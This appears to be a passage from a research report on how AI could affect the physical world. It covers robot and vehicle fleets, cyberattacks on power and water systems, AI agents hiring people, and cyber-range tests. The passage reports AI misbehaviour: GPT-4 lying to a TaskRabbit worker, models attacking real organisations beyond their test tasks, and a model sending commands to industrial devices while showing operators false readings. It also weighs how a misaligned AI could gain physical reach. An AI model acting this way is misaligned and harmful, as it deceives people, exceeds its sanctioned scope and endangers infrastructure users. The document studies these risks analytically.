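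Both surveys ended before Gemini Robotics 2 and the Model Hardware Standard appeared. A useful count would now need at least three numbers: how many real machines accept commands from a general-purpose model, how many hours it directs them, and how often a person or a safety check overrules it. Google, Anthropic and their partners could collect much of this data. Zhu and Cai also want reports on physical AI to state who chooses the goal, who turns it into actions, and which limits lie outside the model. Without those details, a count would treat the Mars rover and Apptronik's humanoid the same, although people reviewed the rover's whole route before it moved.

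### Whether a specialised controller could be misaligned

A specialised controller can learn to do something that nobody intended. In a made-up example, one company's software runs two 100 MW batteries and learns by trial and error to earn as much as possible. If both batteries discharge for an hour, the price is $100 per megawatt-hour and they earn $20,000. If one stays idle, the shortage raises the price to $250 and the other earns $25,000 by itself. The software could therefore learn to withhold power just when the grid needs it. There is some evidence that simple algorithms can learn such behaviour. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices high without communicating with one another.

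This would be misalignment in the ordinary sense, and with gigawatts of batteries it could do serious harm. But the software in the example models only prices and batteries, so it can't plan to deceive a regulator or disable an off switch. Once someone notices the problem, engineers can change the reward or replace the controller without expecting it to resist. A general-purpose model has learned a great deal about people and computers, and could in principle recognise a test or look for a way around a restriction.

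VLAs fall somewhere in between. Many start from a model trained on text and images from the web, and Alt and colleagues warn that they can inherit that model's misalignment. However, a VLA that only turns the current instruction into a few seconds of movement has little opportunity to pursue a long-term plan, while the planner that gives it instructions has more.

Specialised and general-purpose systems can also work together, so the type of software inside a machine doesn't reliably show what controls it. For instance, if a mine's owner let a general-purpose model set the dispatch system's priorities, that model could influence where every driverless truck went without any new software in the trucks.

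## Physical effects reached through digital access

The robots, laboratories and rovers in the last section took instructions from general-purpose models because someone had connected them. Digital access, the ability to act only through computers and networks, can have physical effects even when nobody has set up such a connection. An intruder can send commands to industrial equipment, disable the office computers that a factory needs, or exploit a flaw shared by thousands of vehicles. Anyone with money and a network connection can also hire people to do physical tasks.

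Humans have done all of these things, mostly without AI. Their results are probably the best evidence of what an AI with the same access and skill could achieve. A lot of new evidence on whether AIs have that skill appeared in 2026.

### Attacks on power, heat and water

An industrial control system consists of the computers and networks that run a physical facility such as a power station, waterworks or factory. On 23 December 2015, hackers broke into three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. It was the first confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack. Power returned within one to six hours because staff went to the substations and closed the switches by hand.

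An estimated 73 MWh of electricity was not delivered. California's home batteries would supply that much in about six minutes at their record output from October. The companies' own systems took much longer to recover, and staff were still running parts of the network manually months later.

| Case | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | 1 to 6 hours |
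| Kyiv, December 2016 | About 200 MW lost, a fifth of the city's night-time demand | About an hour |
| Lviv, January 2024 | More than 600 blocks of flats lost heating in freezing weather | Almost two days |
| Bremanger, Norway, April 2025 | A dam released an extra 500 litres of water a second | Four hours |
| Britain, July 2026 | A small power plant went offline | Four days |

Nobody has shown that AI played a part in any of these attacks. They were also small compared with ordinary failures. After the 2019 lightning strike in Britain, relays cut power to more than four times as many customers as the 2015 attack in Ukraine did.

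In the Norwegian case, the hackers gained control of an actuator and moved it as far as it would go, but hurt nobody. Water flowed out at 500 litres a second for four hours, a total of 7.2 million litres, but the river below could reportedly carry about 20,000 litres a second.

Intruders can also reach a lot of equipment with little effect on what it does. In December 2025, attackers got into the control equipment of about 30 Polish wind and solar sites, and into a plant that heats homes for nearly half a million people. They wrecked some devices and cut the operators' contact with the wind and solar sites, but the sites kept generating electricity and the homes still had heat.

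The largest campaign of 2026 was against American water utilities. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counted more than 100 water systems that hackers had targeted in July, with disruption at some of them, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*. Minnesota alone had more than 30 targets, state officials told NPR (McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Some utilities switched to manual operation or told customers to boil their water, as Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, reported. Over about six months, attackers disrupted utilities in at least seven states and caused flooding and loss of pressure, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. (OT, or operational technology, is the equipment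 that monitors and runs physical processes.)

The United States has roughly 150,000 public water systems, most of them small. The systems targeted in July were less than 0.1% of that total. There seems to be no published total of customers affected or hours lost.

Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that Iran-linked groups are suspected of carrying out the campaign. It isn't clear whether they used AI. CISA had warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), a summary of an industry coalition's report.

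The British power plant is the best recent case for duration, but few details are available. It was a small generator, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). Tracey (2026), in *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days*, notes that the plant is unnamed and that the account is based on newspaper reports. Officials said the wider grid was never under threat, according to Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* (2026).

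The plant's capacity is not public, and the figure might not be very informative anyway. If a 20 MW plant that would otherwise have run continuously went offline for four days, it would lose 1,920 MWh of generation, about 26 times the energy lost in Ukraine in 2015. Yet customers might not have noticed, because other plants could make up the difference. Customer-hours without power are a better measure of harm than megawatt-hours not generated.

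On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence" because a Trump administration order requires the term. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that CISA had said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including at infrastructure organisations.

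The FBI describes attacks that run from scouting a target to stealing its data, and it doesn't list damage to equipment among the stages. An attack on a water company's customer records counts as an attack on critical infrastructure even if it never reaches the systems that run the pumps, so the number of such attacks is a poor guide to physical effects.

### Stopping a factory from the office

An attacker can stop physical work without tampering with the machines that do it. Factories depend on ordinary office computers to order parts, track stock, print labels and send invoices. If those computers fail, production can stop even when the robots on the line still work.

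Jaguar Land Rover shut down its computers after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. Production stopped for about five weeks, and the carmaker began a phased restart on 8 October. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that grades such events, estimated the lost output at nearly 5,000 cars a week, or roughly 25,000 in all. It used a model to estimate the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion), spread over more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers and dealers.

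Companies often stop the machinery themselves after a cyberattack. In May 2021, the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut the whole line for about five days as a precaution after criminals locked its business computers. There was no sign that the criminals had reached the pipeline's controls. Petrol stations across the south-east still ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill up.

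A limited computer disruption can stop production at many factories. In early 2022, an attack on one supplier's computers halted all 14 of Toyota's Japanese car plants for a day, reducing output by about 13,000 cars. In August 2023, the same plants stopped again for about a day, this time without an attack, because some of Toyota's servers had run out of disk space.

Disabling office systems can also harm people. In June 2024, criminals attacked the computer systems of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments and about 1,700 operations. One hospital trust later found that a long wait for a blood result had contributed to a patient's death.

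Stopping work in this way requires no knowledge of robots, chemistry or pipelines, so it is the easiest of these effects for a general-purpose AI to produce. It also gives an attacker the least control over what the equipment does. The attackers who stopped car production at Jaguar Land Rover's factories had no means of making the factories build anything else.

### Vehicles and robots that share a flaw

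Cars of the same model usually run the same software, so they share its flaws. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a journalist drove it. They cut its power on a motorway and disabled its brakes in a car park. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

| Machines | What researchers could do | Number exposed |
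|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee and related models, 2015 | Cut the power, and disable the brakes at low speed | 1.4 million recalled |
| Kia cars, 2024 | Unlock, start and locate the car | Millions |
| Unitree robot dogs and humanoids, 2025 | Take over the robot, and spread from it to others nearby | Not published |
| DJI robot vacuum cleaners, 2026 | Drive the robot and see through its camera | About 7,000 |

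The last column shows how many machines had the flaw, not how many anyone controlled. Miller and Valasek controlled one Jeep. The Kia flaw affected far more of the company's range, but it didn't let anyone steer or brake. The man who found the vacuum cleaner flaw was using Claude to help write software so he could drive his own robot with a game controller, and found that thousands of strangers' robots in 24 countries also responded to it. A vacuum cleaner can't do much beyond spying on a household, so an intruder could do less physically with 7,000 of them than with a few dozen trucks.

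Manufacturers can already reach their machines without exploiting a security flaw. In December 2023, Tesla changed the driver-assistance software in about two million American cars by remote update. In 2025, Oslo's public transport company tested an electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop it remotely. Norway has hundreds of these buses. Yutong's access has legitimate purposes, such as maintenance, and there is no evidence of misuse.

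Sellers have used such access against thieves. In 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and shipped them to Chechnya, where they found the machines had been locked remotely.

The worst case would be a harmful update that a whole fleet accepted as genuine. No intruder is publicly known to have changed how a fleet of cars drives this way, but an accident with office computers shows how fast a faulty update can spread. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

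Carmakers sign their updates cryptographically and usually release them in stages, so a bad one might reach only a few thousand cars before someone noticed. A command to stop may be easier to spread than one to drive somewhere, since the San Francisco power cut immobilised hundreds of robotaxis without an attacker.

### People who take jobs from software

Software already directs the movements of far more people than it does robots. Uber reported more than 8 million drivers and couriers a month in 2025. More than 8 million people delivered for the American company DoorDash at some point in 2024, and about 7.45 million for China's Meituan in 2023. These totals can't be added, because they cover different periods and many people work for more than one company.

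Uber alone therefore had about 2,000 workers for every car in Waymo's fleet of roughly 4,000. That exaggerates the difference, since many drivers work only a few hours a week while a robotaxi can run most of the day. Trips are a fairer comparison. Uber reported 3.5 billion rides and deliveries in the third quarter of 2025, and Waymo completed 4.08 million rides in California in the third quarter of 2026. Even if rides in other cities doubled Waymo's total, Uber's would be more than 400 times as large.

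Dispatch software typically predicts how long each job will take, matches jobs to nearby workers and sends those workers offers. Much of the prediction is done with learned models. Workers can decline, so this is closer to advisory use than to closed-loop control, although on some platforms workers who decline too often get worse offers. Alt and colleagues' definition of physical AI excludes all of this.

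A false order can still send human drivers where an attacker wants them. In September 2022, hackers used the Russian taxi service Yandex to send dozens of drivers to the same address in Moscow, where they ended up in a traffic jam that the company said lasted about 40 minutes. Each driver had received what looked like a normal fare and had no reason to refuse it. Most of them, though perhaps not all, would refuse a request to do something strange or illegal.

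Some people will commit serious crimes for a stranger online. In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine, causing about £1 million of damage. The organiser had taken the job from Russia's Wagner mercenary group through a messaging app. The person giving the orders didn't have to be in the country, and an AI with money could in principle have sent the same messages.

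### AI agents as employers

Much less is known about AI agents that hire people. In a widely reported test from 2023, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It told the worker that it was a person with impaired vision. Researchers had prompted and helped the model, and the task was digital.

Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves on request. The shop lost money. In 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco, and Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose employees. Andon Labs legally employed them, so all of Luna's instructions to them had the company's backing.

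RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents book people for physical errands. Its founder announced tens of thousands of sign-ups within days, but that figure counts people willing to do the work, not the jobs available. A *Wired* reporter who offered his services there found that the jobs were mostly publicity for AI companies.

There is no reliable count of the physical tasks that AI agents have paid people to do. They would be hard to count, because an agent with a browser can order a delivery, book a courier or hire a locksmith through the same forms as anyone else, and the person who turns up may never learn that the customer was an AI. The total is probably still tiny compared with the billions of jobs that platforms dispatch, but a shortage of willing people doesn't seem to be what limits it.

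### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can attack computer networks. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and lets a model try to take them over without human help.

| Range | What it simulates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, then 6 of 10 with a newer version |
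| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system and its office network | Claude Mythos Preview: none in April, then 3 of 10 with the newer version |
| Zero Energy | A company network with strong security | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy result, which AISI published on 1 December, is the most impressive. The range took five months to design, build and secure and, unlike the earlier ranges, had no deliberate weakness, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

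AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so a member of the public couldn't expect the same help. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a company's computers, not a power station. The result is most relevant to attacks like the one on Jaguar Land Rover, where disabling the company's network was enough to stop its factories.

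AISI's Cooling Tower test simulates an industrial control system, according to The Decoder. Claude Mythos Preview failed the test in April, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version of the model passed in three of ten attempts the following month, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports.

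Both of the older ranges are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to the network. Three successes in ten under those conditions wouldn't mean the same rate against a real power station. But the models that solved Zero Energy are much stronger than the one that solved Cooling Tower, which had been held back by office networks, so they would probably do better on Cooling Tower too.

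### Tests on industrial equipment

The consultancy Booz Allen used real equipment in a test network in Virginia that stood in for a factory. The network had hundreds of devices, including industrial controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robot arm. The researchers gave frontier models eight goals, and the models achieved them all, Pogorelec reports. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took control of it and moved it.

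In one run, the model went from breaking into the network to acting inside its control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, access to a single system connected it to 14 industrial devices. According to its output, it could send them commands while showing the operators false readings. A person had to approve any step with a physical effect, so the robot arm's movement was not entirely the model's decision.

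This is the best public evidence that current models can use network access to move physical machinery. It comes from a company that sells cybersecurity services and built the factory itself, and the press account gives no success rate over repeated attempts. Eight goals out of eight could mean that the models nearly always succeed or that each succeeded at least once.

Frenos, another security company, tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems, without carrying them out. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, gives the results of 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan:

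- Three of the ten models succeeded about 90% of the time.
- Three models that the researchers considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts.
- The best foreign model with openly available weights succeeded 36.2% of the time, and the best American one 5.2%.

Oddly, some frontier models did much worse than the three leaders. Frenos didn't name any of the models, so outsiders can't tell why. The company also used fairly simple software to guide them, and its co-founder thinks a better setup would have raised the scores. The figure for open models matters because their developers can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them.

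*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that Claude helped develop attack strategies in a separate test on controllers used by water utilities and other industries.

The closest real case to these tests is an intrusion that the industrial security company Dragos described in May 2026. The intruder used commercial AI, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations. The AI singled out a water-sector system as a possible way to reach industrial controls. Pogorelec writes that Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached those controls.

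### When models acted outside their tests

In 2026, several models that were supposed to attack simulated targets attacked real ones. AISI disclosed one such case in August. It had given agents internet access during a cyber test, and in a small number of runs they went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they targeted organisations as well as individuals, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026).

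AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring. It was ready to resume most of its work by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which describes the incident as one of several across the sector.

Anthropic disclosed four other cases between July and September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal their actions. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

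Compared with cyber range results, these incidents are better evidence that models can get into networks whose owners never agreed to a test. They are weaker evidence about what a misaligned AI would choose to do, because people had told these models to attack something. As far as the public accounts show, none of the models reached industrial equipment or caused a physical effect.

### From a network to a chosen effect

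Causing some disruption is much easier than causing a particular effect. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service, as Sabin points out. Opening one valve at the right moment, or cutting a city's power for a week, takes several more steps once the intruder is inside the network.

1. **Reaching the equipment.** Many operators separate their office computers from the ones that run the plant. Claude Mythos Preview got no further than the office side of Cooling Tower in April.

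2. **Understanding the process.** A command to open a valve is of little use to someone who doesn't know what flows through it. Every plant is different, and the expertise and effort required have often discouraged hackers. Security specialists now think that AI is lowering this barrier, according to Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*.

3. **Getting the equipment to obey.** In Booz Allen's tests, one controller initially refused a command to stop, and a local setting prevented a motor from starting. The models often found another way. An independent safety system would be harder to get around.

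4. **Making the effect last.** Ukrainian engineers restored power by hand in hours, and American water utilities switched to manual operation. An attacker who wants a long outage has to damage equipment, prevent repairs or keep coming back.

These steps protect a particular target better than they protect a whole industry. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting through all four at any one waterworks. A chosen town is then fairly safe from a single attempt. But if the attacker tries 100 waterworks, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

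1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%,

with five successes on average. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 attempts would cost $16,800. A real waterworks could be easier or harder than that range, so the price is only a rough guide, but it suggests that money wouldn't be the main obstacle.

The harm from those five successes would depend largely on the staff at each site. The IT Nerd reports that in a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Ukraine's engineers needed at most six hours to restore power in 2015. An attack that disabled the controls for a week would require manual operation for longer than most of the surveyed organisations said they could fully sustain it.

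## Comparing the counts on common scales

It isn't obvious what a combined total of robots, driverless cars and drones measures. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), RAND's paper on robotics and frontier AI, charts the worldwide total of mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones beside the size of the US federal workforce, including the armed forces and reserves. The machines far outnumber the workforce, and Vermeer and colleagues conclude that the officials responsible for overseeing them will be "vastly outnumbered".

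### What RAND's total can mean

The chart's inputs are sales and market figures, many of them forecasts, so they measure a flow. RAND presents the result as a stock of robots, but the chart's note gives no lifespan for the machines and no allowance for scrapped ones. The sources include a forecast for partially autonomous cars, most of which will still need a driver, and a market page for consumer drones. The categories RAND added do not include factory arms.

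The comparison also compares robots worldwide with a workforce in one country, although the argument concerns robots in the United States. And officials don't have to supervise machines one by one. In autumn 2026, after several of Waymo's driverless cars had driven into construction zones, California's motor vehicle department banned the whole fleet from the state's freeways in one decision.

The total is more useful as a rough ceiling on how many machines a future AI might be able to use as bodies, though it gives very different machines equal weight. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a hacked Roomba could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, and their worst cases involve robots that combine mobility, dexterity and enough onboard computing to run an advanced model. The total is also not a count of AI, since robotics and AI "do not always go together", as the Stanford Emerging Technology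 Review (2026) notes.

The same problem appears if one adds up some of the better counts available:

5,000,000 factory robots + 1,000,000 Amazon robots + 400,000 spraying drones + 5,684 mine trucks + 4,488 Waymo cars ≈ 6.41 million

The trucks and taxis make up 0.16% of this total. Removing them would lower it only to 6.40 million, although they include the heaviest machines and the only ones that drive on public roads. The total also probably includes some of Amazon's arms twice.

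### Four measures for each fleet

Rated power is the most that a machine's motors can deliver, or the most that a battery can supply or absorb. It gives different kinds of machines a common unit. The table also includes two measures of control: the share of operating decisions that no person approves at the time, and the largest number of machines that one command could reach. Brackets show ranges.

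| Fleet | Machines | Combined rated power | Decisions without human approval | Most machines one command could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | 4,488 | 1.3 GW (0.9–1.6) | 99% (95–100%) | 4,488 |
| Amazon robots | 1 million | 1 GW (0.5–3) | 99% (95–100%) | About 7,000 by routing; up to 1 million by update |
| Factory arms | 5 million | 15 GW (5–50) | 100% (95–100%) | About 2,000 (assumed) |
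| Kraken energy platform | Over 500,000 home devices, plus grid sites | 5.7 GW (3.2–5.7) | 80% (50–100%) | Possibly all |
| *Networked, not run by AI:* connected cars | 300 million (assumed) | 30,000 GW | Few, because drivers decide | About 2 million, in one Tesla update |
| *Networked, not run by AI:* power stations | No reliable count | 9,600 GW | Many, by fixed rules | Usually one site |

Waymo's figure comes from two of its recalls, which are a better source than press estimates of the fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that both recalls appear to cover every Waymo car in the country. The figure has grown by about 18% since the spring, when a recall report from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, listed 3,791 driving systems.

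The recalls also show how many vehicles one command can affect. Waymo dealt with the closed-lane problem by removing freeway trips from its whole network, not just in California. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, it had been able to update every affected car before the spring recall because it owns the fleet. But being able to update every car doesn't guarantee a fix. The second November recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and Waymo was still working on a fix at the end of the month.

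The number of Amazon robots that one command could reach is less certain. A bad routing command would probably stay within one building. The largest published fleet in a single building is the 7,000 robots in Ontario, California, a figure from T&D World's *Robot Charging* (2026), an article for electricity planners. The upper figure of a million applies to a shared software update. PC Gamer's *Amazon will soon deploy more bots than it employs people* quotes Amazon as saying that it designed its DeepFleet model for the "entire fleet", but that doesn't prove that one command can reach every robot today.

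Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots should accept updates only while plugged in at authorised charging stations. This would stop an intruder from altering a robot in the middle of a job. It would do less against a bad update from the owner's own system. Amazon's drive units, for example, charge for about five minutes after every hour of work, so such an update could reach a whole floor in little more than an hour.

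The figure of 2,000 factory arms is an assumption about a large car plant with one central system. Many arms aren't connected to anything beyond their own production line, so one command would usually reach far fewer.

### Power under software control

The measures can be combined into a single estimate:

P = N × r × u × d

Here N is the number of machines, r is the rated power of each, u is the share running at a typical moment, and d is the share of decisions that no person approves. P is the total rated power of the running machines, reduced in proportion to the share of decisions that a person approves.

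**Robotaxis.** Most of Waymo's cars are Jaguar I-Paces, with motors rated at about 290 kW. A range of 200 to 350 kW allows for the newer Ojai. Waymo's 50 million miles a quarter come to about 120 miles per car per day, which takes five to eight hours at an average of 15 to 25 mph. So 20% to 35% of the fleet is moving at a typical moment, and the calculation uses 30%. If each of the 161,824 stops with remote help in California lasted two minutes, they would total about 0.3% of driving time, so 99% is probably a cautious value for d.

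**Amazon's robots.** T&D World says a warehouse robot uses 0.5 to 3 kW in operation. The top of that range doesn't fit the article's charging times, because five minutes at 7 kW, its fastest charging rate, supplies only about 0.6 kWh, too little for an hour's work at 3 kW. The writer advises companies that supply power for robots, so he may have a reason to emphasise demand. Pio, which sells small storage robots, has the opposite incentive and says its own use 100 watts on average. Rated power has to cover short peaks as well as average use, so 1 kW per robot is a reasonable assumption for Amazon's fleet, with a range of 0.5 to 3 kW.

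The charging cycle would allow about 92% of the robots to work at once, but some will be idle or under repair, so the calculation uses 70% as the share working at once (range 40% to 90%). People take over some of the picking arms' work, but arms are at most about 1% of the fleet, so this hardly affects the average.

**Factory arms.** There is no published average rated power for all 5 million arms. Small arms need a few hundred watts and large ones 10 kW or more, so the calculation uses an assumed average of 3 kW, with a range of 1 to 10 kW. An arm working two shifts a day, five days a week, would be busy 48% of the time. The calculation lowers this to 40% to allow for stoppages, with a range of 20% to 70%.

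**Battery platforms.** Kraken is the best platform to use here because Fluence's larger total includes equipment that its software only monitors. Kraken publishes combined power, so N × r is 5.7 GW, or 3.2 GW without the home devices. A two-hour battery that charges and discharges fully once a day is active for a little over four hours, or 18% of the time. The calculation uses 20% (range 10% to 40%). It also uses 80% for the share of the time that software decides without approval, because other companies' traders may direct some sites.

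| Fleet | Calculation | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | 4,488 × 290 kW × 30% × 99% | 0.39 GW | 0.17–0.55 GW |
| Amazon robots | 1 million × 1 kW × 70% × 99% | 0.69 GW | 0.19–2.7 GW |
| Factory arms | 5 million × 3 kW × 40% × 100% | 6 GW | 0.95–35 GW |
| Kraken | 5.7 GW × 20% × 80% | 0.91 GW | 0.16–2.3 GW |

The low end of each range combines all the low inputs and the high end all the high ones, so the true value is unlikely to be near either end. Even so, the ranges for Waymo, Amazon and Kraken overlap too much to rank them reliably. Factory arms probably come first, but that depends on what counts as a decision. Nobody approves each movement of a welding arm, because an engineer fixed the whole path in advance. No good survey shows what share of arms learned models run, but if it is 5%, only 0.3 GW of the 6 GW is under learned control, which would put factory arms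 slightly below Waymo.

### Networked equipment without AI

Much more machinery is connected to networks than is run by AI. Figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency imply that the world's power stations had a capacity of about 9,600 GW at the end of 2024. World electricity output averages around 3,500 GW, or 37% of that capacity. Nearly all large stations use computerised controls, though many keep them separate from the internet.

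The table's figure for connected cars is based on an assumed 300 million cars with a built-in data connection and an average engine power of 100 kW. Estimates of the number of cars vary widely, and this one could be wrong by 100 million or more. The combined rating of 30,000 GW would be about three times that of all the power stations, because even a small car has a powerful engine that it rarely uses.

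The formula gives almost nothing for these cars, since their drivers make the decisions. To estimate digital reach instead, one can replace d with the share of running equipment that an intruder could control. Suppose that share is 1%:

- Power stations: 9,600 GW × 37% × 1% ≈ 36 GW
- Connected cars, with 5% on the road: 30,000 GW × 5% × 1% = 15 GW

The four AI-run or software-run fleets total about 8 GW. Access to 1% of the power stations would mean access to more than four times as much power. The 1% is an illustration, not an estimate of how vulnerable the stations are. Breaking into many separate sites is also harder than sending one command to a fleet.

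Access to a car's network connection may also give little control over the car, as with the Kia flaw. Tesla's 2023 update is better evidence of what a manufacturer could do. If each of the two million cars it covered is rated at 200 kW, their combined rating is 400 GW, about 300 times that of Waymo's fleet.

The formula also works poorly for power stations. Control systems that follow fixed rules adjust the stations' output from second to second without anyone's approval. Counting the stations the same way as welding arms would put thousands of gigawatts under "software control", though nearly all of it involves no AI.

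### What a kilowatt leaves out

Ten robotaxis have a combined motor rating of 2.9 MW, close to the peak cooling load of the campus plant in DeepMind's trial. A robotaxi can injure someone within a second, but a building without cooling usually takes hours to become dangerous, so staff have time to respond.

Kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed, is a better guide to the harm a vehicle could do in a collision. According to MIT's *Autonomous Mobile Robots for Enhancing Warehouse Logistics*, an early Amazon drive unit weighed 110 kg, carried 450 kg and moved at 1.39 metres a second. Fully loaded, it had about 0.54 kilojoules. A robotaxi weighing 2,300 kg has about 207 kilojoules at 30 mph, roughly 380 times as much.

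Speed limits can reduce a machine's kinetic energy without changing its motor. A car has 52% less kinetic energy at 45 mph than at 65 mph, so Waymo's withdrawal from freeways made its fleet less dangerous in a way that rated power doesn't measure. Vermeer and colleagues propose limits on speed, range of motion and torque for some robots for much the same reason.

The harm a machine can do also depends on where it can go. A factory arm may be strong enough to kill someone inside its cell, but it can't leave. An attacker who controlled thousands of arms could ruin products and break tools, but people outside the cells would be fairly safe. Amazon says its older drive units typically work behind fences, though the newer Proteus doesn't need them.

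Rated power also overstates how much work some machines do. An electric car uses roughly 0.35 kWh a mile, so Waymo's fleet draws an average of about 8 MW over a quarter. If Amazon's robots charge at 4 kW, the middle of T&D World's range, their charging cycle implies that each draws about 0.33 kW while working. With 70% of the fleet running, that comes to 230 MW. Amazon's total is therefore nearly 30 times Waymo's when measured by power drawn, but less than twice Waymo's when measured by the rated power of the machines in use.

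T&D World suggests using warehouse robots' batteries to support the grid, and estimates that a site with 500 robots could have up to 1 MWh of storage. At the same ratio, Amazon's fleet would have up to 2 GWh. But the robots take turns charging, and only about one in 13 would normally be plugged in. At 4 kW each, those robots would draw about 0.3 GW, spread over hundreds of buildings.

For batteries, the share running is the right input only if the concern is a sudden stop. An idle battery can start within seconds, whereas an idle factory arm with no part in front of it can do very little. A platform's full 5.7 GW of batteries could therefore matter even when the formula yields only 0.91 GW.

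The harm from stopping a fleet depends on what can replace it. A Waymo passenger can usually call a human driver, since robotaxis drive only about 0.04% of California's miles. An idle car factory has no quick substitute, as the Jaguar Land Rover shutdown showed. Amazon is probably more like the factory, since the 2,000 workers in its Ontario building couldn't easily carry half-tonne shelves by hand if its 7,000 robots stopped. A stop there wouldn't need a hostile command. Logistics Matters' *Bot for heavy duty role* reports that Amazon programmed Hercules robots to respond safely when the power or Wi-Fi fails, which presumably often means standing still.

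### How the ranking changes

| Measure | Waymo | Amazon | Factory arms | Kraken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | 4th | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Combined rated power | 3rd | 4th | 1st | 2nd |
| Power under software control | 4th | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Rated power of a typical machine | 1st (290 kW) | 4th (1 kW) | 3rd (3 kW) | 2nd (4 kW, home devices) |
| Rated power one command could reach | 2nd (1.3 GW) | 3rd (up to 1 GW) | 4th (6 MW) | 1st (up to 5.7 GW) |

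Waymo has the fewest machines, but they are the most powerful apart from Kraken's grid batteries. The contrast between number and power is even greater for large mine trucks. Each has an engine of about 2,000 kW, so 500 of them match the combined power rating of Amazon's million robots.

Factory arms drop from first to last when ranked by the reach of one command, because each plant usually has its own controls. That ranking would change if a manufacturer could update a million of its arms at once, since one command would then reach 3 GW, more than Waymo's whole fleet. Robot makers don't publish how many of their arms could receive such an update.

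## Does a misaligned AI need machines of its own?

A misaligned AI that turned against people today would have few machines to use. Software controls roughly 8 GW across the fleets with usable figures, and learned models run only part of that. People disagree about how much protection this gives. Some argue that an AI can't safely attack the people who run its power stations, make its chips and repair its equipment. Others argue that an AI with only computer access could acquire everything else it needed, including machines.

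### The case that bodies are a real limit

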